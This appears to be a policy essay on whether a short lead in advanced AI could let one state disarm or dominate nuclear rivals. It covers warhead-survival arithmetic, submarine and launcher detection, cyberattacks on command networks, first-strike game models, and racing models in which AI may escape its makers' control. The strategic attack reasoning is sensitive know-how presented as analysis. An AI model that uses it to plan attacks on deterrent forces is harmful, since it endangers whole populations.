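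A country can use open-weight models without having to steal or imitate closed ones. As long as companies keep publishing them, a country with enough chips can stay within about four to seven months of the best closed models, at least on the tests above. Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI put the cost of one attempt on its simulated network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger. This would not help if every attempt stalled at the same step. If progress became much faster while open-weight models still came out four months late, they would be of little use for keeping up.

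The Cipher Brief article goes further and denies that crossing any single AI threshold gives a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one. It argues that whoever equips its forces fastest may hold the military advantage. The American military can take more than a year to certify a supplier and its model, so a four-month lead could disappear before any soldier benefited from it.

This is a strong argument about the present, but it does not address Drexler's argument. Even if a technology improves smoothly, without any threshold, a day's lag can put a rival at a tenfold disadvantage if the improvement is fast enough. A government can also skip certification. An intelligence agency that wanted to attack a rival's computers could run a new model from its own data centre on the day the model was ready.

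## What it takes to turn a technical lead into a decisive advantage

A government that breaks into its rival's computers on the day its new model is ready has used its lead quickly, but it does not yet dominate the rival. Drexler's third premise supposes that a government with such a lead could do so. Bostrom's standard for a decisive strategic advantage is "complete world domination", as quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* sets a lower bar. The leader must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, and must plausibly be willing to do so.

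The leading country can't meet even the lower standard while other countries can answer any order with a nuclear threat. Against a nuclear power, it would have to build working forces from its designs, escape nuclear retaliation, beat or avoid the rival's other defences, and keep control afterwards.

### From designs to forces

The political scientist James Fearon expects a delay between an AI system's idea and its military use in almost every case. He makes the argument in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). In his example, an AI system works out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well, but someone still has to build the factories and settle countless details of production. The armed forces then have thousands more decisions to make before the swarms are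 of any use, and the people making those decisions disagree and keep information to themselves. Fearon writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people, but he intends the argument to cover AI far beyond human ability too.

Replicators could cut the manufacturing time to days if their owner had stockpiled feedstock and power, and automated engineering could cut the design time. Neither would do much to speed up the rest of the process. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025 that even if a technology changed overnight, a state planning to disarm a nuclear rival would have to test it, update its doctrine and rehearse thousands of steps, all without provoking the rival to strike first.

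Software that analyzes intelligence is the main exception. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. A model that could analyze them all might produce a military advantage within days, without a new factory or anything else a rival could see. By contrast, a country that filled the ocean with sensors would give others plenty of warning.

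The rival's forces also change slowly, which favours the leader. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), considers what tenfold faster progress in undersea sensing would mean for the Columbia class, the new American missile submarines. The navy expects each boat to serve for about forty years. If sensing advanced ten times faster throughout that time, a boat would have to stay hidden through four centuries' worth of progress at the old pace.

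Aschenbrenner expects a similar acceleration in weapons generally. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he suggests that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a one-day lead would equal ten days of ordinary progress, and a seven-month lead would equal about six years, not much more than the American lead in missiles with multiple warheads.

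### How many warheads would survive

Suppose the rival has 100 nuclear warheads, and the leader's strike has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 100, the strike would need a 0.9^(1/100), or about 99.9 percent, chance of destroying each one.

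| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives | Chance that five or fewer survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 6% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 62% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | Almost 100% |

Much of the disagreement about disarming strikes is about how much retaliation an attacker could tolerate. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, requires the attacker to destroy almost all of the rival's launchers, so that the damage in return is acceptable. Winter-Levy thinks an attacker would want to destroy every submarine at once, because a single one could carry as many as 200 warheads. If a strike is 95 percent effective, a government that could tolerate five nuclear explosions on its territory has a better-than-even chance of success, while one that could tolerate none has almost no chance. Five warheads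 could destroy five cities, and an elected government would probably accept that only if it believed the alternative was its own destruction.

Real warheads would not survive or be destroyed independently of one another. If the 100 warheads were on five submarines, 20 on each, and the attacker had an independent 95 percent chance of sinking each submarine, the chance of destroying all 100 would be 77 percent. The average number surviving would still be five, but any failure would leave at least 20. In the extreme case, where one hidden flaw could ruin the whole attack, the attacker would have a 95 percent chance of complete success and a 5 percent chance of facing all 100. Assuming that warheads survive independently therefore understates both the attacker's chance of complete success and how bad a failure could be.

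A missile defence would multiply the effect of the strike. If the strike destroys 95 percent of the warheads and the defence stops 98 percent of the rest, each warhead has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving, and the chance that none arrives is again 90 percent. On average, the strike alone would leave five of the 100 warheads, and the defence alone would let two through. The rival can respond by building more warheads. With 600, about as many as China has, the chance that none arrives would fall to 55 percent.

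An attacker would also have trouble believing such figures. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a method works at least 99.9 percent of the time takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and nobody can test an attack on a rival's submarine fleet even once. Lalwani asked Rodriguez to imagine telling the president that an AI system knew for certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president might not believe it, and might not act on it if he did. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could estimate the odds reliably, because the attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps and no one could rehearse it against the real target.

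### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean for months at a time, and seawater blocks radar. Searchers mostly have to listen, but only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it and shipping noise masks it. Submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in 2009.

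AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, underwater drones and satellites, or by hacking the systems a navy uses to track its own submarines. Winter-Levy considers these the most likely routes but allows that AI could invent methods nobody has thought of. A submarine's owner could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon reports his colleague Andrew Lim's suggestion that countries worried about detection at sea could keep missile submarines in large lakes such as Superior and Baikal. Fearon also cites the analyst Edward Geist, who thinks merging all the sensor data may be mathematically intractable for any computer. This is a much stronger claim than saying the task is hard, and even if true, it would not rule out a simpler method of detection.

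Mobile launchers, which carry missiles on heavy trucks, look more vulnerable. Governments display them in parades, so a program can learn what they look like, and AI is good at the kind of pattern recognition needed to find them in satellite images. Even narrowing a truck's location from a province to a few valleys would leave the attacker with far less ground to hit.

However, the trucks can move while an attacker's missile is in flight. If the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its starting point, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres in open country. At 80 kilometres an hour, the area is four times as large. Winter-Levy gives faster driving as an example of a defence that needs no advanced technology. Lalwani adds netting over roads and dummy launchers. With nine convincing dummies for every real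 truck, the attacker would need about ten times as many warheads. In a crisis, a state could also hide its launchers by shooting down satellites, but this might start the war it was trying to avoid.

Pimpale rates the attacker's chances more highly. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he argues that for decades no nuclear power has been able to disarm its rivals safely, and that a large AI lead could change this. The calculations above partly support him, because AI does not have to be perfect at any one task if it improves detection, attack and defence together. But the improvement would have to cover every type of weapon the rival has, so a state that could find all of China's truck-mounted missile launchers would still have to find its submarines.

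### Silencing the order and stopping the missiles

A leading state that could block the order to retaliate would not need to find every weapon. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think an attack on computer networks may be the most plausible way for AI to undermine deterrence. A command bunker 700 metres underground is safe from AI-guided missiles, but the network that connects it to the submarines and launchers may be vulnerable to such an attack.

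The obvious defence is to keep these systems off outside networks, as nuclear powers already largely do. Fearon recommends doing this much more rigorously. He expects that strong encryption, combined with random codes printed on paper, could protect the radio links. He also notes that the disruption would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow the government. But an intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to arrive, so a one-hour network failure could be long enough for such an attack.

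A state can also give its forces instructions in advance. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed. The Soviet Union went further with a system called "dead hand". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) treat this system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, which they think might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Automation would make silencing the leadership less useful to an attacker, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war.

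Missile defence is the slowest route. AI might design better interceptors and direct them more accurately, but the leader would still have to build them in large numbers and deploy them where others could see. Replicators would speed up the building. The rival could use decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or weapons that are not missiles at all. Fearon points out that Russia's fear of American missile defences seems to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean. A desperate enough state might smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities beforehand. Fearon compares this with drug smuggling, which governments have never managed to stop, and he seems to doubt that AI would detect every such bomb.

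### How long countermeasures take

Fearon concludes that even with superintelligence, each side could still destroy the other's cities, which he considers the main military fact of the nuclear age. He says no AI can break the laws of physics, predict a general's coin toss, or know enough to forecast the outcome of a complicated war. He allows an exception for an AI that could control people's minds, though he thinks nuclear weapons might then be a minor worry.

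These are good reasons to think that a prepared state could keep its deterrent, but weaker reasons to think that an unprepared state could restore it in time. Fearon himself says that the speed and effectiveness of countermeasures depend on politics and organisation. Winter-Levy argues that if AI progress produces a military advantage faster than threatened states adapt, a "window of vulnerability" opens, during which a disarming strike might work.

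Suppose each side begins work as soon as its AI is good enough, the leader on an attack and the follower on a countermeasure. Then

window = lag + time to field the countermeasure − time to field the attack

If the leader needs two years to build an undersea sensor network, and a follower one day behind needs one year to make its submarines harder to hear, the follower will finish almost a year before the network is ready, and the leader will never have a window in which to attack. But if the leader can locate mobile launchers with a one-day software update, and the follower needs a year to build dummies and tunnels, the window lasts a year. With no lag, it would be only a day shorter.

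In examples like these, the lag matters much less than the difference between the two fielding times. Two countries with equally good AI could both be vulnerable for a year if attacks are quicker to prepare than countermeasures. A day's lag becomes important only when both sides can field their systems in hours or days, as they might in a contest between programs on computer networks. Drexler's replicators would bring physical weapons closer to that speed, but they would also speed up countermeasures.

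The follower may also start early, since road netting and submarine patrols do not depend on advanced AI and could be in place before either side makes the breakthrough. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (November 2025) warns that governments are not prepared to respond at the speed AI will require, and that AI will weaken or circumvent parts of their present defences. If so, the danger comes largely from delay that governments could avoid.

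### Means other than bombs

Drexler was thinking mainly of machines that could infiltrate a country and help to govern it, rather than of a better nuclear strike. He observed that police, who have no use for nuclear weapons, do have uses for listening devices and drugs. An attacker with such tools might reach the people who control the missiles without having to find the missiles themselves.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raise the related possibility of a "superweapon" in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Pimpale reads the paper as accepting that AI could in theory give one state a decisive strategic advantage. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, which considers such a "wonder weapon", quotes a comparison with the Spanish conquistadors and the Aztecs. The comparison supports less than it seems to, because Cortés took two years to conquer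 the Aztec capital, had help from smallpox and many thousands of local allies, and faced an enemy that had no way to destroy Spanish cities.

Nobody can estimate how long an unknown weapon would take to build or how others might resist it. Fearon complains that if AI may have any ability that physics allows, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research at once, by force if necessary. Pimpale tries to narrow the possibilities. He expects early superintelligence to reach technologies that people can already foresee, perhaps those they would otherwise develop in the next 20 to 50 years, before it reaches anything wholly unexpected. His candidates include drone swarms, biological weapons, cyberweapons and nanotechnology. As an example of such foresight, he points out that H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel.

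A technical lead would give a decisive advantage only if it removed at least one of the conditions on which deterrence rests. The victim's leaders must be able and willing to retaliate, their weapons must still work, and the retaliation must hurt the attacker. A plague that killed most of a population within weeks would still leave submarine crews at sea with their missiles. Drexler's infiltrating machines might be able to disable the crews and weapons, but only after getting aboard the submarines.

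The leader may also be unable to threaten rivals with its advantage. Some capabilities are useful as threats because rivals know about them, but a capability that works only as a surprise is not. Pimpale notes that a covert capability has to be used to be of any value. If the leader's advantage depended on secret machines in enemy submarines, for example, it could not gain obedience by announcing them, because the enemy would search the submarines.

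### Conquest and control

A leading state might leave its rival's nuclear weapons alone and try to win in some other way. Fearon argues that this is likely to achieve little, using North Korea as an example. The United States has thousands more warheads and a vastly larger economy, yet it cannot safely invade, and its superiority has not persuaded the Kim family to give up its weapons. Fearon compares wars between states without nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which are decided by strength, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can therefore outbid a stronger opponent.

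The leader could still win smaller contests over places that matter less to its rival, or defeat countries without nuclear weapons. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Better AI targeting might help China disable American bases near Taiwan at the start of an invasion. Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders once both sides had it, because attackers have to cross open ground. Before then, a leader that could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications might do very well, "at least in the short run." Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise accepts that AGI would bring military advantages but thinks people easily overestimate the benefits of having it first.

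Winning battles does not guarantee political control. Winter-Levy mentions Vietnam, where overwhelming American technology failed to secure it, and the same happened later in Afghanistan. Drexler would answer that machines could do the surveillance and policing. A common rule of thumb for occupying forces is 20 soldiers or police per thousand inhabitants, or 28 million for a country of 1.4 billion people. Replacing each of them with a 100-kilogram robot would require 2.8 million tonnes of robots. The ten-gigawatt molecular factories described earlier, making 8,600 tonnes a day, would need about eleven months to produce them. Better surveillance might reduce the number, but an occupation on this scale would still take far longer than a day to prepare.

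Under Pimpale's lower standard, the leader would only have to stop its rivals from building advanced technology. It could watch chip factories and data centres instead of whole populations, which would take far fewer machines. But it would have to keep this up indefinitely, and its rivals must already have lost the ability to threaten the leader's cities.

### A lead that compounds

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines whether the leader in AI could grow until its economy was much larger than the rest of the world's combined. One argument is that growth after AGI may be faster than exponential, in which case even a small initial advantage would keep widening, as on the accelerating curve described earlier.

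Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calls the resulting condition a *decisive economic advantage*. In his model, a leader and a follower compete in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much computing hardware they have. Three kinds of feedback can widen the gap:

- Better AI speeds up the development of AI, as in an intelligence explosion.
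- Wide use produces experience and data that improve the models, which encourages wider use.
- Income from AI pays for more hardware, which allows better models and wider use, and so brings in more income.

The leader's advantage shrinks as its ideas spread to the follower. If they spread fast enough, the gap closes, as it did after Britain's early lead in industrial machinery.

Sytsma's short article about the report, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, describes 4,000 runs of the model with different assumptions. He counted an advantage as decisive when the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. Between 40 and 60 percent of runs reached that threshold, depending on how long the initial lead lasted and how quickly investment could adjust. Of those runs, 96 percent involved AI speeding up its own development. In 82 runs the leader reached it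 without this, almost always by reinvesting in hardware.

The percentages depend on the ranges of assumptions fed into the model and are not forecasts. The model treats AGI as a perfect substitute for human labour and leaves out any failure to control it. It also has only two competitors, so the follower cannot find allies.

With an intelligence explosion, the median run took about 10 years to reach the threshold, although some took only three. Without one, the median was about 14.5 years. A lead that takes years to compound gives a follower many more chances to respond than the single day in Drexler's scenario. Measures that slowed both the leader's research and its expansion prevented a decisive advantage in more than 90 percent of the hardware-driven and other accumulation cases, even after the income gap had reached five to one. In intelligence explosions, the same measures worked only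 12 percent of the time. The follower still has to act early, because weak measures taken early generally did better than strong ones taken late.

Sytsma measures income and does not claim to measure military power. American output is already roughly a thousand times North Korea's, ten times his threshold, and North Korea remains independent. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also rejects the idea that AGI automatically brings dominance. It describes how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as the technology develops.

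An economy a hundred times larger would still help the leader in ways that North Korea's survival does not rule out. The leader could pay for sensors across the ocean, several layers of missile defence and a large reserve of replacements for whatever failed. It could also buy the cooperation of countries that a rival might otherwise rely on. How far the leader could get would depend partly on whether its rivals intervened. Forethought leaves aside whether they would use force to stop it from pulling ahead.

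## Why a short lag gives both sides a reason to strike first

A state that expects a rival to outgrow it can gain most by using force early, while the two are still roughly equal. Drexler (2006) thought that this rough equality, which a balance of power is meant to provide, could itself be dangerous. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his 1986 book, he imagined two gunmen facing each other with weapons drawn. Their power is balanced, but whoever shoots first eliminates the threat from the other. He used the image to warn that even if rivals developed the new technologies together, they might end up with fearsome weapons and no defense.

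A short lag can lead to both preemptive and preventive attacks. The gunmen have a reason to attack preemptively because they fear what will happen in the next second. A state that is falling behind may attack preventively because it fears what its rival will be able to do next month.

### Reciprocal fear

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed the first fear in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder goes downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But either may fire in self-defence because he suspects that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

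An example with invented numbers shows when fear of attack becomes dangerous. Suppose peace is worth 100 to each of two countries. Striking first is worth 60, being struck first is worth 0, and if both strike at the same time, each gets 30. A country that is sure its rival will wait does better to wait. If it thinks the rival will attack with probability p, waiting is worth 100(1 − p) and attacking is worth 60(1 − p) + 30p, so attacking becomes the better choice once p exceeds about 57 percent. If new weapons raise the value of striking first from 60 to 90, the threshold drops to 25 percent.

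At that lower threshold of 25 percent, suspicion can grow until both governments have a reason to strike, even if neither wants a war. For example, one government puts the chance of attack at 20 percent and decides to wait. The other overestimates its rival's fear, puts the chance at 30 percent and prepares to strike. When the first government notices the preparations, its own estimate rises above 25 percent.

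A second-strike capability makes this much less likely. If retaliation would leave an attacker with a payoff of only 5, whatever the other side did, a country would have to be 95 percent sure of being attacked before it struck first. Unlike the gunmen, who cannot shoot back once they are dead, the country could also wait to find out whether an alarm was false, because its submarines would survive an attack.

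In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three preemptive wars since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. Governments therefore seem to resist the temptation to strike first better than the theory might suggest. For most of that time, though, no weapon could have disarmed a great power within hours.

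### A promise the rising state cannot make

The political scientist James Fearon, whose doubts about AI and nuclear weapons appeared in the previous section, asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight at all. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there should usually be a settlement both prefer. In one of his answers, which also involves gunmen, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would prefer peace to a gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other to keep the agreement. Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*.

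A preventive war can start in the same way. A rising state may offer its declining rival generous terms today, and may even intend to keep them. But once it is stronger, it can demand better terms, and no court can hold it to the old ones. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several seemingly different causes of war.

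In this example, whose numbers are only illustrative, two states compete for a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war in the first period settles who gets the prize in both. The declining state would win it with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce its payoff by c. By the second period, its probability of winning falls by d.

If it attacks now, it can expect 2 × 0.6 − c, or 1.2 − c. If it waits, the most its rival can give it today is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period, the rival has to offer only as much as the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 0.6 − d − c, or nothing if that number is negative. The declining state therefore attacks when

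1.2 − c > 1 + max(0, 0.6 − d − c)

| Cost of war (c) | Fall in chance of winning (d) | Value of attacking now | Most it can get by waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | Waits |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | Attacks |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Waits |

In the second row, the state attacks even though its rival has offered everything there is to offer today. With these numbers, it attacks only if both its chance of winning will fall by more than 0.4 and the losses from war are less than 0.2. A fast shift in power therefore makes war more likely, while the prospect of damaging retaliation makes it less likely.

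A slow decline can also cause a war if it lasts long enough. Suppose there are eleven periods instead of two, and war costs 0.1. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.1 in ten equal steps, it gains 0.1 by attacking at the start. If the whole fall comes in the first step, it gains 4.6. A faster fall makes attacking much more tempting, but a slow one might still tempt a patient state with a long memory.

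The example also assumes that the declining state can lose only the prize, whereas Drexler's word "fatal" suggests something worse. If the stronger rival would also inflict a loss of 0.4 in the second period, waiting is worth at most 0.6, and the state in the last row attacks after all. So a government that expects conquest or destruction may accept a very damaging war, but only if it believes the war would be less bad than what it fears.

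The leader can be in a hurry too. If growth stops at a ceiling, its advantage lasts no longer than the lag, as shown earlier. Suppose the leader would win a war with probability 0.9 today but only 0.5 tomorrow, after its rival has caught up. Under the same rules, it attacks if war costs less than 0.8. So it would attack even at a cost of 0.5, which was enough to restrain the declining state in the table. At the end of his chapter on dangers, Drexler similarly writes that if the outcome of an arms race is in doubt, the leading force will probably use its strength to stop its opponents catching up. He counted this in favour of his proposed defences, since they would then have to resist only attacks prepared in secret.

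The follower thus has a reason to attack before the leader's breakthrough, and the leader has a reason to attack after it. A lag of several years leaves time between those moments for governments to change, anger to fade and negotiators to meet, while a lag of one day leaves hardly any.

### Starting the build-up first

Mark Gubrud applied similar reasoning to replicators in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). He thought a confrontation between two roughly equal powers would lack both arms-race stability and first-strike stability.

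Gubrud assumed that replicators could copy themselves in about fifteen minutes. They would multiply and build more specialised machines, which would make the weapons. The whole build-up might take as little as a day, and would slow down only when matter and energy began to run out. Until then, each generation that a country missed would roughly double its disadvantage. A government that spent an hour debating whether to respond would miss four generations and fall behind by sixteen to one. Gubrud thought an imbalance of only a few to one might be enough for a successful preemptive strike.

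This also makes disarmament fragile. Two countries might keep only small forces, but each would know that the other could multiply its forces overnight at little cost. Gubrud doubted that countries would go on producing so much less than they could. One might cautiously begin to build more, its neighbours would notice and respond, and soon all of them would be doubling their forces.

He also thought perfectly matched rivals were unrealistic, because one side would have faster replicators or more territory. The weaker side might therefore start early and in secret, then feel compelled to use its advantage once the other side found out. An established superpower that saw a challenger growing quickly might attack for the opposite reason. The follower's and the leader's motives for striking first would then arise within a few hours of each other.

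His argument about first strikes concerns places that nobody owns, mainly the oceans and the space near the Earth. Both sides would fill them with small armed machines, so hostile forces would be mixed together instead of facing each other across a border. An attacker could send its order in advance and have every machine fire at the same instant. The victim's machines might counterattack automatically, but a warning cannot travel faster than light, and processing it adds further delay. Larger fleets would also put the machines closer together. If both fleets grew a thousandfold in the same volume of sea, the distance between neighbours and the time a shot needed to cross it would both shrink to about a tenth.

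On land, by contrast, the distance from a country's border to its interior does not shrink as its arsenal grows, though Gubrud still expected very fast missiles to cross it in minutes. He thought missile submarines would lose their protection because nothing that large could hide in an ocean full of tiny sensors. Weapons deep inside a country's own territory would be safer, since the other side's sensors and machines could not enter it so easily. The mixed fleets would therefore be the first targets, and a commander might hope to destroy them without provoking an attack on his country's cities. Gubrud considered that possibility but thought a war would probably not stay so limited.

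Even defensive measures could provoke an attack. He suggests that replicators could dig deep shelters for an entire population, perhaps in days, and that a country could move people out of its cities within hours. In the example above, this would lower c for the country with the shelters. Its rival would see that its own threat of retaliation was weakening and that it had only a few days left to use it.

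Replicators might also weaken trade as a restraint on war. Gubrud expected countries to make most goods at home from local materials, and to lose a common interest in a peaceful world as trade declined. *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, also warns that advanced nanotechnology threatens both nuclear deterrence and the trade that ties countries together.

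Gubrud thinks advanced AI could lead to the same problems without assemblers. People have always limited how fast a country can arm itself, because they get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. A country whose machines did all the work could go to war as soon as someone gave the order. It could also use its factories to build more factories, though far more slowly than molecular machines could copy themselves. Davidson and Hadshar expect robot factories to double every year, and at that rate an hour's hesitation would make no measurable difference.

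Gubrud himself had doubts about the war. He expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until the new machines were very refined, and even then he was not sure that politicians would dare to attack a large arsenal. A state that was behind in nanotechnology could build more warheads, and he thought one with the resources of China or India could have tens of thousands within about a decade. He also thought it implausible that any country would get far enough ahead to disarm all the others, but he considered the fear that one might do so the most compelling reason to expect an arms race. His paper therefore gives more support to the claim that states would race than to the claim that nuclear powers would attack each other.

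### Racing at the cost of safety

Racing is also dangerous when the technology could escape its makers' control. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. More care slows the team down, but the winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe.

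When the teams know each other's abilities, a small lead allows only a little safety. Suppose two teams each think a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. The follower loses nothing by taking every risk. The leader can take care only up to the size of its lead, with both measured in the same units. With a lead of 0.5, it chooses a care level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With a lead of 0.1, the chance is 90 percent. If each team instead thought a rival's safe victory was half as good as its own, a lead of 0.1 would allow a care level of 0.2, and the risk would be 80 percent.

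In the model, teams also take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's abilities. A team that knows it is behind also knows that it must gamble to win, so better intelligence about a rival does not always reduce the danger.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks whether a big enough disaster would frighten competitors into stopping. In his model, two equal and risk-neutral countries are racing to deploy AGI, and whoever deploys first ends the game. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe and produces a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs *each* country D. The safety probability rises with the time spent on research, so an early deployment is a more dangerous one. The two countries can expect

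leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. The country prefers to lead whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

For example, suppose the prize is 100, the cost of deployment is 10, the chance of safety is 80 percent, the loss from a disaster is 1,000 and the follower's share is zero. Deploying first is worth 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and letting the rival deploy is worth −200. Each country prefers to go first, although it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls the range of prizes that produce this result the *suicide region*. With these numbers, a country on its own would deploy only for a prize above 262.5, but a country in a race would deploy for any prize above 12.5. If the loss from a disaster is 2,000, the threshold for a country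 on its own rises to 512.5 and the threshold in a race stays the same, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

Nuclear deterrence works differently in his model because a country that holds back survives, so waiting is worth zero instead of −200. If π is now the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, and the other numbers stay the same, attacking is still worth −130, so the country waits. Making nuclear war more destructive raises the prize needed to justify an attack. This holds only while the other side also waits, which a second-strike capability encourages. Drexler's gunmen have no such assurance, so waiting may well be fatal for them.

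The cancellation depends on assuming that the rival will deploy if you don't. Suppose instead that both countries could hold back, with a payoff of zero for each. A country that expects its rival to deploy with probability q then gets −200q by waiting and −130 by going first, so it deploys only if q is above 65 percent. With a disaster of 2,000, the threshold rises to about 83 percent, so a worse disaster does discourage deployment. The game is then a version of Schelling's, in which both sides prefer to hold back but neither is sure the other will.

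A model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND (2025) allows this kind of restraint. As Tan describes it, cooperation is stable when the expected harm from losing control of AI is greater than the advantage of being first. He replies that their model covers the decision to start racing, whereas his covers a race already under way and takes the opponent's acceleration as given. Whether he is right depends on whether governments can still stop late in a race, which cannot be determined from the mathematics.

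His assumption that the loser gets almost nothing is just as important. If the follower could expect 45 percent of the prize, the racing threshold in the example would rise from 12.5 to 125, and neither country would rush to deploy for a prize of 100. This assumption restates the premise about decisive advantage, so the obstacles to turning a lead into domination are reasons to doubt it.

The race gets worse if a country believes it is more careful than its rival. If it puts its own chance of safety at 80 percent and the rival's at 70, then with a disaster counted as a loss of 1,000, its incentive to go first grows from 70 to 170. In this case, the more worried a country is about a disaster, the stronger its reason to hurry. With monitoring, a leader that sees its rival is far behind may take its time over safety, but a follower that sees the leader about to finish may release an unsafe system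 in desperation.

Both models explain why a state might take reckless risks with its own technology, but neither includes an attack on the rival. They can therefore account for arms-race instability but not for war.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The best historical evidence on preventive attacks comes from attempts to stop other countries building nuclear weapons. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks that governments carried out or considered between 1941 and 2000. A state was more likely to attack or consider attacking if it had already fought the other country, the other country was highly autocratic, or their foreign-policy interests differed widely. So the prospect of a shift in power matters most between countries that already have reasons to distrust each other. This counts against the idea that fast technology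 alone would turn friendly countries into enemies.

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is the classic case of a preventive attack. Israel also destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria did not retaliate. On 13 June 2025 Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities, military leaders and scientists, and on 22 June the United States bombed three of the nuclear sites. Israel's attack was preventive in the terms used here, because its stated aim was to keep Iran from getting a bomb, though Israel called it preemptive. Iran retaliated by firing hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar. The retaliation was serious, but it did far less damage than a nuclear power could have inflicted.

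None of these targets had nuclear weapons, and attackers have been much more cautious when retaliation could be severe. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 but let China test its first bomb. In 1969, when China had only a small arsenal, a Soviet official asked how Washington would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack them. In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared plans to bomb North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon but chose to negotiate, partly because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. These cases fit the worked example, in which a state holds back because war would be very destructive, even when it expects to lose a lot of power.

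The attacks have also had uncertain results. After Osirak, Iraq began a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb. After the strikes of June 2025, international inspectors could no longer verify the whereabouts of more than 400 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium. AI would be an even harder target, because a government can keep copies of a model's weights in many places and its rivals might not know which data centre mattered.

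### Going to war over AI

Rendall and colleagues point out that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but they give several reasons why leaders might not do so over AI. Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and policymakers with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. A military attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme. The United States and China, the leading countries in AI, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless, such as running a data centre. For this last point, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 working paper on the risks of preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND.

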